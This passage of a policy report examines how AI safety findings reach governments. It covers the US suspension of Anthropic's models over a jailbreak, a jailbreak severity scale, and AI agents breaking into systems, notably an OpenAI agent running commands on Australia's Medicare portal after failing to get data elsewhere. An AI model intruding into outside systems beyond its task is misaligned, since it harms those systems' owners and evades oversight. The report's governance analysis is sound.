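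Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that, according to an unnamed source, Anthropic had made matters worse by choosing Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". She has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. If the source is right, officials acted on a technical claim from an executive they trusted and discounted a technical rebuttal partly because Moussouris wrote it.

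### How testing ended the suspension

Anthropic's engineers travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. An unnamed US official said Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had the technical knowledge to go through the model's behaviour line by line, took a larger part in the talks.

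Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion is compatible with the official's account, because strong safeguards can still contain a gap that testers want closed.

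The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to over 100 approved American companies and federal agencies, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had decided appropriate safeguards were in place. He removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The order came about a day after Jassy's warning and lasted 18 days, during which specialists did most of the technical work.

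As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four parts:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
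- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Such a scale would have given both sides common terms for judging the flaw's urgency on 12 June, but it might not have settled the argument. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two parts. Anthropic also called the method relatively simple, which would raise its score on the third. The outline published in June does not explain how to combine the scores, so an official who cared most about ease of use could still have called the flaw urgent.

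People disagree about how the suspension will affect companies' willingness to cooperate. Kessler said developers now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary route. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress think tank, feared developers would become less open. OpenAI's experience fits Kessler's view in the short term, because the company initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

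### Would a central body have acted differently?

Personal contact was extremely fast. Jassy's conversations served as the submission and most of the routing, because Bessent could bring together the people with the power to act. The 2024 clearinghouse design would probably have led to a slower decision, although it includes a direct route to the National Security Council for the gravest threats.

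Acting before verification is complete can be sensible. Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw is serious. Suspending the model while they test it is worthwhile if leaving a serious flaw open for that period would do more than 20 times as much harm as the shutdown (1 ÷ 0.05). With a model as capable as Mythos 5, reasonable people could put the harm that high. But this argument only justifies a suspension that ends when the tests do. In their letter, the members of Congress had to ask what criteria would end the controls and who would apply them.

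A central body might have compared Fable 5 with other models, found the flaw minor and asked for a quiet repair. But it might also have imposed the same controls, since the NSA, a standing agency with plenty of expertise, reportedly wanted them before Amazon had found anything. And if the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, waiting for complete results could have left attackers free to use it for days.

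The case is also a poor test of personal contact because Anthropic was already suing the government for designating it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about military use of its models. Sacks denied that this influenced the decision, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether security was the real motive. The same call about a company on good terms with the White House might have led to a weekend repair and no order. The fusion centre that Hersman proposed the following month would give such warnings a permanent destination, but officials would still have to decide how much to trust the company concerned.

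## How quickly do reports of AI incidents reach the governments affected?

Amazon's concern about Fable 5 reached the US Treasury secretary on the same day the company's chief executive first mentioned it to officials. Reports of actual break-ins by AI agents can take much longer. At least four large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) admitted in 2026 that their models had entered real organisations' systems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian-language report on one of the cases.

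### Five intrusions in 2026

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers intrusions that began in badly configured tests. The dates for Australia's Medicare portal come mainly from government emails, and those for Google and Meta from The Insider.

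| Intrusion | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the Prime Minister |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | | | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini: three companies | May | | | By late September |
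| Meta's model: outside systems | | | | By late September |

A blank cell means these accounts don't give the date, although other documents may. The table also leaves out any intrusion nobody has noticed. In October OpenAI was still checking its agents' tests from as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, so it could find an intrusion that had gone unnoticed for most of a year.

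Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. The attack was hard to miss because hundreds of agents took control of some of the company's production servers, according to Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*. The Medicare breach was much quieter, and the agency that runs the portal didn't detect it. OpenAI found it only while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

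### The Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs its statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a senator asked for them.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

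OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to The Insider, Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregate statistics. Thinkable Review mentions some doubt about whether this was a hack or just an AI system reading published information. The second explanation is hard to accept because OpenAI says the agent ran commands on the server, which reading published information does not involve.

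OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tips from the public at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, Australian time. Staff first saw the email at 2.12 pm on Friday, began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

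Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September and complained about OpenAI's delay in reporting it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The delay is usually given as 84 days, but that figure counts from the date of the breach in American time to the date of the email in Australian time. In a single time zone, the delay was just under 83 days.

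Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. He said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and that it would support compulsory reporting. By then, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Anthropic told the same hearing that it knew of no incidents of its own involving Australian government sites.

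On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. News reports differ on what this commits it to. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models misbehave. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting with a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published text creates no duty and sets no start date. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Albanese went further than the text, saying that national AI standards, due by the end of the year, would require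 a proper way of notifying incidents. The government also plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and is expected to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

Bot Mutiny reports that the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Services Australia was one of the reviewers, so it helped judge its own handling of the email. Without the documents tabled two weeks later, the public would know much less about the nine days between the email's arrival and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it.

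### Where the time went

News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. For the last nine days, Services Australia had the report, but the officials who coordinate a national response did not.

A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first delay, because a company that hasn't noticed an incident has nothing to report. Developers would do better to monitor agents while they are running and restrict which outside systems the agents can contact. Searching old records is a poor substitute. By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents.

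Agencies can also monitor their own systems for breaches. Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government had failed to detect the breach. In late September the government ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Better detection would also help agencies find breaches by criminals, who will not report them.

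A legal deadline would best suit the second delay, provided the law accepts an incomplete report. The company could first report which system the agent entered, when and how, and which of these facts it had confirmed, then send the explanation later. While OpenAI was gathering facts, Services Australia did not know that it had a flaw to fix, and somebody else could have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that AI had cut the typical time between the detection of a flaw and its use in an attack from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if the true figure were 10 days, 29 days would be too long to wait.

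Early notices would sometimes be wrong, and there could be many of them. OpenAI's notifications to more than 100 organisations alone would match the lowest annual workload in the 2024 clearinghouse proposal. An office receiving early notices would need enough people to sort them, and it should let companies correct mistakes without treating the first version as a false statement.

Companies may also stay silent because they fear punishment. Thinkable Review argues that governments should rely on laws against hacking and hold developers responsible for what their agents do, instead of working out rules with the industry. Liability does give companies a good reason to prevent intrusions. Australia's plan tries to keep that incentive without discouraging reports. It would penalise serious failures but is expected to give some protection to companies that report in time. That protection would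 weaken deterrence least if it reduced fines but still let victims claim compensation.

Australian officials were responsible for most of the third delay. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia provided for security tips, which was poorly suited to telling a government that an AI agent had broken into one of its sites. The email described a "security vulnerability", and staff handled it as one, confirming the flaw before they told anyone outside the agency. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre but checked the tip inbox only once a day, and this email waited almost 36 hours.

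Governments should staff a contact point at all hours and require it to forward any report of an AI intrusion to the national coordinator the same day, marked as unverified. Developers could also copy the coordinator into the first message. The rule should also cover when to tell the police. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics.

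High-level contact didn't shorten any of these delays. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by then, although Altman may not have known about it. Executives can only tell governments about incidents they know of, so personal contact depends on reporting inside the company as much as an official channel does.

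For a rough estimate of each remedy's effect, suppose that a developer notices an intrusion within seven days, about as long as OpenAI took to recognise its role in the Hugging Face attack after it ended. The developer then reports it to the agency within 72 hours, New York's deadline for certain incidents, and the agency forwards the report within a day.

| Change | Days from breach to Prime Minister's office |
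|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Developer notices within 7 days | 45 |
| Developer gives notice within 72 hours of discovery | 66 |
| Agency forwards the report within 1 day | 84 |
| All three | 11 |

Faster detection saves the most time, but it depends on companies' internal technical work, which a government can't easily check. The other two changes are easier to write into a rule, and together they would have saved 34 days.

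### How a warning crosses a border

OpenAI is an American company, so its report on Medicare had to go to another country. Sending it directly to the agency concerned was sensible, because that agency had to fix the flaw. An early warning would also have helped other governments, since AI agents that can enter one country's website may well be able to enter another's.

Government testing institutes have had an international network since 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that the network's members have run joint tests, including a July 2025 exercise on AI agents. In February 2026 the network published agreed practices for automated tests. This work makes it easier for institutes to understand each other's results without repeating every test, but agreeing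 on test methods does not commit them to alert each other when an AI agent escapes control.

AISI and CAISI have a closer link. In 2024, under their earlier names, they agreed to work together and jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. When both institutes test the same model, neither has to wait for the other's report. If only one discovers a danger, passing it on is harder because that institute's agreement with the developer may require it to keep the details confidential. The institutes could avoid a delay by getting each developer's consent, before testing begins, to share urgent findings.

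The United States and China have less reason to trust each other's warnings. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between their presidents, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel would be most clearly useful in a case like the Medicare breach. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government website, officials in Beijing might take it for espionage. A prompt message from Washington, with enough technical evidence for Chinese specialists to verify it, could make a hostile response less likely.

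The US government could send that message only if it knew about the intrusion. Federal law doesn't require developers to report intrusions, so US officials might learn of it from the Chinese government. A company that took 83 days to tell the affected government could be just as slow to tell its own. The channel with China therefore depends on companies in each country reporting incidents quickly to their own government.

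### Incident reporting in 24 countries

Only six of the 24 countries examined in a November 2026 assessment by the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Researchers from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the work. Seven countries had stable arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and 14 had them for taking part in international bodies, aligning standards and sharing test methods.

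The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped the answers into 22 topics and graded each topic from S (highest) to D, counting S and A as relatively stable. The questions on incident reporting include whether a country has an official channel, requires reports by law, covers near misses, and has handled actual incidents. The questions about practice require evidence of action since January 2024, so a new law alone is not enough for a "yes".

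Rules and channels count only if they specifically address AI. An inbox for general cybersecurity tips, like the one at Services Australia, would not qualify. This may underrate some countries, because an efficient general office could handle an AI intrusion well. But the Medicare case supports the stricter approach, since a report that looked like an ordinary software flaw was handled routinely.

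The percentages are rough. With only 24 countries, two more good grades would raise the share for incident reporting from 25 to 33 per cent. The researchers chose the countries partly because public information about them was available, and they warn against applying the results to other countries. They also caution that a country may have arrangements they could not find. The results would therefore omit secret links between intelligence agencies, which may be the fastest channels some governments have.

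The assessment's cut-off date was 31 August, before the Australian government knew about the Medicare breach and before the United States created its Super Intelligence Force. Several large AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, contributed to the wider report. That is a reason to check the grades against the underlying laws and official records, although the other evidence makes the gap between attending international meetings and exchanging warnings plausible.

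The grades also measure only whether arrangements exist, not how fast they work. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries name specialist contacts for cross-border incidents, agree when to escalate a report and how soon to respond, and practise together. It cites a multinational exercise in April 2026 in which the World Health Organization tested how information would move in a health emergency. Organisers of a similar exercise for AI could send a mock report at night to each country's public contact address and time how long it takes to reach someone able to act.

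## How can sensitive findings be protected and still be open to outside checks?

Everyone who sees a risk assessment could leak it, but errors in a finding are hard to correct when only a few people see it. Governments therefore have to decide which parts of an assessment to keep secret, from whom, and for how long.

### What needs protection

The most dangerous part of an assessment is usually the method, such as the prompts that got past a safeguard or the steps a model took to break into a network. Criminals and hostile states could copy these.

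Trade secrets, such as how a company trained its model, need protection from competitors and foreign spies. Intelligence about groups that want to misuse AI has to be kept from those groups, because they could work out who informed on them. Staff who report concerns may need their identity kept from their employer, and removing their names may not be enough if only three or four people ran the test that raised the concern.

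An assessment's conclusion is often less sensitive than any of this. In its Zero Energy results, AISI published how often each model took over the network and under what conditions, which gives little practical help to someone planning an attack.

### How officials limit who sees a finding

A security clearance permits someone to see classified information up to a certain level. Governments grant it after investigating the person's background. Under the need-to-know rule, the person must also need the particular document for their work, so a cleared specialist in nuclear weapons would not normally see a finding about malware. This limits the damage one disloyal person can do, but officials can misjudge what analysts need to know, as the CIA did before the Iraq war.

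Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a developer's staff may not learn how their own model scored on the NSA's classified benchmark if they lack clearance. This would make it hard for engineers to fix any weaknesses the benchmark reveals.

One solution is to put a tear line in a classified report and write the text below it so that it can be shared with people who have a lower clearance or none. Suppose the NSA finds that an unreleased model can break into a control system used by water companies, and an informant says that a foreign group is trying to get the model. The report's author would describe the method and the informant above the line, and below it tell water companies to disconnect the system from the internet by Friday. The author must make sure the lower part doesn't give away the upper part, for example by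 naming the exact faulty component. The author should also state how certain the finding is, because readers of the lower part can't examine the evidence.

Testing is harder to arrange because the developer doesn't want its model copied and the NSA doesn't want its test questions copied. If the government runs the model on its own computers, the developer has to trust the government's security, but if officials use the developer's computers, the developer could record the questions. A secure testing site with no outside network connection and staff from both sides present reduces both risks, but few organisations have one.

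Public-records laws contain exemptions for sensitive material. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, agencies can withhold classified information and trade secrets, but they must release any parts of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. California and New York instead exempt developers' reports as a whole. This gives companies more certainty but makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the state office did anything with a report.

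The law firm Ropes & Gray advised companies to examine the confidentiality terms under Executive Order 14409 closely before sharing a model, because the details were still unsettled in June. Contracts with outside evaluators should name the government offices that an evaluator may always warn, because a non-disclosure clause meant to stop leaks to competitors can otherwise block those warnings too.

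Whistleblower routes let staff report wrongdoing without publishing secrets. Under a 1998 US law, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. An NSA analyst who believed that officials had misled Congress about a model could probably use this route, but an engineer at an AI company usually could not. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that whistleblower protection becomes more important as developers and the government work more closely together.

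### Why sharing a finding carries legal risk

A company that wants to tell the government about a danger may still hear from its lawyers that it should wait.

Export controls can make it harder to warn an ally privately about a dangerous capability than to publish the same facts. American rules can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even if both people are in the United States. A developer may therefore have to check whether it needs a licence before sending details of a dangerous capability to AISI. The rules generally don't cover information that is already public.

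Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers share findings with each other, but this raises a concern under competition law. If rivals exchange release plans or agree to hold back a product, the arrangement may look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety.

The third risk is liability. If a developer tells officials in March that its model could help hackers, and hackers use it against a hospital in June, the hospital's lawyers could cite the warning as proof that the developer knew. Ropes & Gray raises this problem with the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, since a court could demand the data that companies had shared. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 20 November that experts saw uncertainty over liability as a main reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy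 Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduced some of these risks for cyber data. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" (technical signs of an attack or a weakness) and ways to defend against them. The act protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing and from competition claims, and it exempts the data from disclosure requirements.

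The act was written before generative AI and doesn't specifically address it. A software flaw that a model discovered would probably qualify for protection. A jailbreak is less certain to qualify, and a test showing that a model gives serious help with a biological hazard would almost certainly fall outside the act. The developer in the earlier biological case would therefore have to rely on whatever confidentiality terms it could negotiate.

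At the start of December 2026, the act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. It had lapsed twice before, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the act doesn't protect anything new they share.

The lapses seem to have done little damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, has said he hasn't seen much change in sharing despite the lack of a long-term extension, Bureaucracy Times reports. But the lapses were short, and companies had good reason to expect Congress to renew the act, so they may behave differently if it expires permanently. In a 1 November letter, 35 business associations argued that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the act provides.

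An industry coalition wants Congress to keep a provision in the House's defence bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035. The provision would also define AI and require the government to be able to share threat data in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a free speech provision barring officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people say, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The dispute could leave companies that report AI-related cyber threats without protection, even though it isn't about AI.

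Compulsory reporting of cyber incidents is also behind schedule. The 2022 law's 72-hour reporting deadline can't take effect until CISA issues a rule, and CISA missed its own October 2025 deadline for issuing it. The rule has been at the White House for review since 1 October 2026.

### What the United States has stopped publishing

As of 10 September 2026, the administration had not published its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it had finished more than a month earlier, according to CBS News (2026). Some secrecy was inevitable because the benchmark is classified, but the administration has also kept unclassified parts private. A White House official said that the government would not necessarily publish unclassified material, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. Only developers and researchers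 who need the criteria would have access to them.

tportal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing in early August. Both accounts could be right if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor adds that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the political left and right has called for the framework to be published.

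In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models and share its results inside the government. White House officials also had it remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In November, more than three months after the framework was finished, the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. It has still issued some guidance, including October's joint practices for handling incidents, but this doesn't include results for any particular model.

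The centre's reporting line changed as well. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarises an October report by The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. None of these reports describes anyone changing a finding.

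### The arguments over this secrecy

Publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. Hickok accepts this point, although she opposes much of the order. Criminals could also use a detailed assessment of a model already on sale to choose which product to buy. On the reporting line, a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

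The Associated Press reports that some people also think being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more funding. This is plausible, since the executive order didn't mention the centre and Gold Eagle left it out. A warning from its scientists might now reach someone powerful on the same day. But Congress approves the centre's budget, so the president's interest alone can't guarantee more money.

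Critics worry that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives the GAO no role and doesn't let the public obtain the criteria or results through records requests. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would find the decision hard to contest. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust an American intelligence agency to certify AI systems for them. Ropes & Gray says foreign developers' own governments may object to them giving a model to the NSA.

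Leicht is more sympathetic to the security case but thinks secrecy tends to reinforce itself. Once information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and secure facilities to handle it. Civilian agencies then take part in fewer decisions and lose the experience they would need to challenge that argument.

Secrecy also makes technical errors harder to find. AISI published its findings about models cheating, so evaluators elsewhere could check their own tests for the same problem. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar flaw, only a small group of people can notice it.

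Security is a convincing reason to keep test questions, methods and intelligence sources secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the framework's procedures, such as how a developer applies, how long officials keep a model and what happens if the two sides disagree. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from these procedures, while a small developer needs to know them to decide whether to take part. The administration has not publicly explained why it can't release them.

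### Who could check the government's work?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director would both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It offers the most detailed remedy, proposing that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government under contract. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience working with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

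Under this plan, a centre's cleared staff would see the benchmark and the results, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessor examines them. It admits that the extra step takes time and money. The delay should be manageable if the NSA relies on a centre's tests, but repeating them all could use up much of the 30 days.

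The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would pay for checks on its own agency's work. The public would see no more than it does now unless someone published the results.

The plan became less promising as a way to inform Congress six weeks after the federation published it. On 20 November, President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House before answering questions from Congress and to withhold communications that the administration considers privileged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Contractors that disobey could lose their contracts. Higham (2026), in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*, quotes the order as covering contractors' "communications or work with the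 executive branch". This seems to include the research centres and any AI developer with a federal contract. If a senator asked such a developer what it had told the NSA, the White House might review the answer first.

The federation's other proposal would be easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on the functions an organisation performs. Everyone could see the rules for early access to powerful models, and a water company that was turned down could ask which criterion it had failed. Nobody outside the government would learn anything new about what the models can do.

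Legislators could see much more, because members of Congress can receive classified briefings by virtue of their office, although their staff need clearances. Administrations often restrict the most sensitive matters to a few party leaders and senior members of the intelligence committees. Those briefed can ask why officials ignored a warning, but they need cleared specialists to help them judge a technical test. Congress may soon press harder for answers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, among other subjects.

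An audit office such as the GAO could examine the process over a longer period. Its cleared auditors could read a sample of files to check how long each finding took to reach a decision, whether the NSA applied its threshold consistently, and whether public statements matched the test results. Congress would get the full audit, and the public would get a version without the sensitive details. But an audit usually takes months, so it would improve how later findings are handled and do little for an urgent one.

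CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House Accord's signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to aim for a committee of each company's board to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The board would see the results, but the reported terms don't commit the companies to sharing them with Congress or the public. The Associated Press points out that companies can stop using outside evaluators or limit their access.

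Delayed publication suits findings that become less dangerous with time. The agency would set a publication date when it decided to delay, and would have to give written reasons for any extension. For a software flaw, the date could be a few weeks after a fix was available. The full method in the biological case might never be safe to publish, but the agency could eventually reveal that it had received a warning, when it acted and what it decided.

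A public summary can appear much sooner. It would give the model's name, the type of danger, the strength of the evidence and the main limits of the test, but leave out the method. AISI's account of Zero Energy shows that a government can do this for a serious cyber finding.

| Remedy | Who sees the full finding | What others see |
|---|---|---|
| Research centres as assessors | Cleared staff at the centre and the deciding agencies | Nothing, unless the government publishes it |
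| Published trusted-partner criteria | The same people as now | Everyone sees the rules for early access |
| Briefings for legislators | Selected members and their cleared staff | Whatever the committees can release |
| Government audit office | Cleared auditors, for a sample of cases | Congress and the public see reports on the process |
| Auditors under the Accord | The auditor and the company, including its board | Not specified |
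| Delayed publication | Agencies at first | Everyone sees the safe parts after a set date |
| Public summaries | The same people as now | Everyone sees the conclusion and its limits |

Public summaries and government audits work best together. A summary lets outside scientists question a surprising conclusion while it still matters. Officials could write a misleading summary, but they would be less likely to do so if auditors might later compare it with the confidential file.

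### Leaks and records under the two arrangements

A trusted individual adviser can keep a finding within a very small group. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 3 per cent if three people know it (1 − 0.99³), and about 39 per cent if 50 people at a coordinated assessment body know it.

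But a body doesn't have to show every member the whole finding. If 10 specialists among the 50 see the dangerous method and the rest see only the text below a tear line, the chance that the method leaks falls to about 10 per cent. The adviser's advantage also depends on the three people handling the finding carefully. If they discuss it on ordinary phones and this raises each person's risk of leaking it to 5 per cent, the chance of a leak is about 14 per cent, which is higher than the body's 10 per cent.

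A warning passed between a few senior people can still become public quickly, as happened in the Fable 5 case. Within days, officials and people close to the companies were telling reporters about private calls, and Bloomberg had obtained Lutnick's letter. Much of what came out was about who had said what to whom, which is embarrassing but would help an attacker little.

A body has a clearer advantage in keeping records. Senate investigators could trace the errors about Iraq's weapons because the intelligence agencies had written so much down, and Australia's emails showed where the report of the Medicare breach had been delayed. By contrast, no published document settles whether the White House had asked for Amazon's opinion of Fable 5. American law requires the president's staff to preserve official records, but the public generally can't request them until five years after the president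 leaves office, and an outside adviser's phone call may leave no record.

Informal reporting by CAISSI's staff could combine the disadvantages of both arrangements. Just as many people at the centre could leak a finding, and if officials gave their instructions in conversation, an auditor might be unable to find out who had asked for a change or why.

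## How could a government combine a central body with trusted advisers?

A government could have specialists in a coordinated assessment body examine a finding and a trusted adviser take their conclusion to the leader, much as Killian did for Eisenhower's science committee. The specialists can find out whether a warning is true, and the adviser can get the leader's attention within minutes. The table compares this combination with each arrangement alone.

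| Test | Adviser alone | Body alone | Body whose findings an adviser carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours, if the adviser hears of the finding | Hours to sort a report, then an uncertain wait for a senior official | Hours to sort a report, then minutes to reach the leader |
| Accountability | Often no record, but it is clear who gave the advice | Full record, but many people may share responsibility | Full record up to the adviser's conversation with the leader |
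| Expertise | One person's knowledge | Specialists in several fields, who may make the same errors | The same specialists, plus someone who can explain their doubts |
| Information security | Very few people, who may handle the finding carelessly | More people, but each sees only what their role requires | The body's staff, plus the adviser and the leader's office |

The weak point of this combination is the conversation between the adviser and the leader. If the adviser leaves out a caveat, the leader can be misled despite weeks of careful testing, and the specialists may never find out. The leader should therefore also read the body's summary, including any dissent. The adviser should have no part in running the body, or the leader will get no second opinion. Adding an adviser slightly weakens security because more people know about the finding, but a leader rarely needs to know the dangerous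 method itself.

### Which warnings need an adviser?

The best arrangement depends on how soon the harm could happen and how quickly somebody could check the warning.

A new jailbreak of a model already on sale is urgent and fairly easy to check. The body should start testing at once, and the adviser should tell the leader the same day that a test is under way. Routine test results are also easy to check but can usually wait, so the body can deal with them alone. If the adviser brought every result to the leader, the leader would soon stop paying attention.

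Suppose instead that an informant says a group is using a model to design a pathogen. Testers can establish only what the model is able to do, so the leader has to decide without being sure what the group is doing. The combination is most valuable in this case, because the adviser can explain the uncertainty and specialists who disagree can put their case to the leader in person.

Slow dangers that are hard to verify, such as AI systems that help build their successors, are easy to neglect. The central body would study these dangers with outside experts, and the adviser's job would be to get them onto the leader's agenda.

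Relying on an adviser alone is better mainly when the warning is about the central body itself. If the body's staff are hiding a finding, or its own agents have attacked someone, the leader needs to hear about it from someone outside the body.

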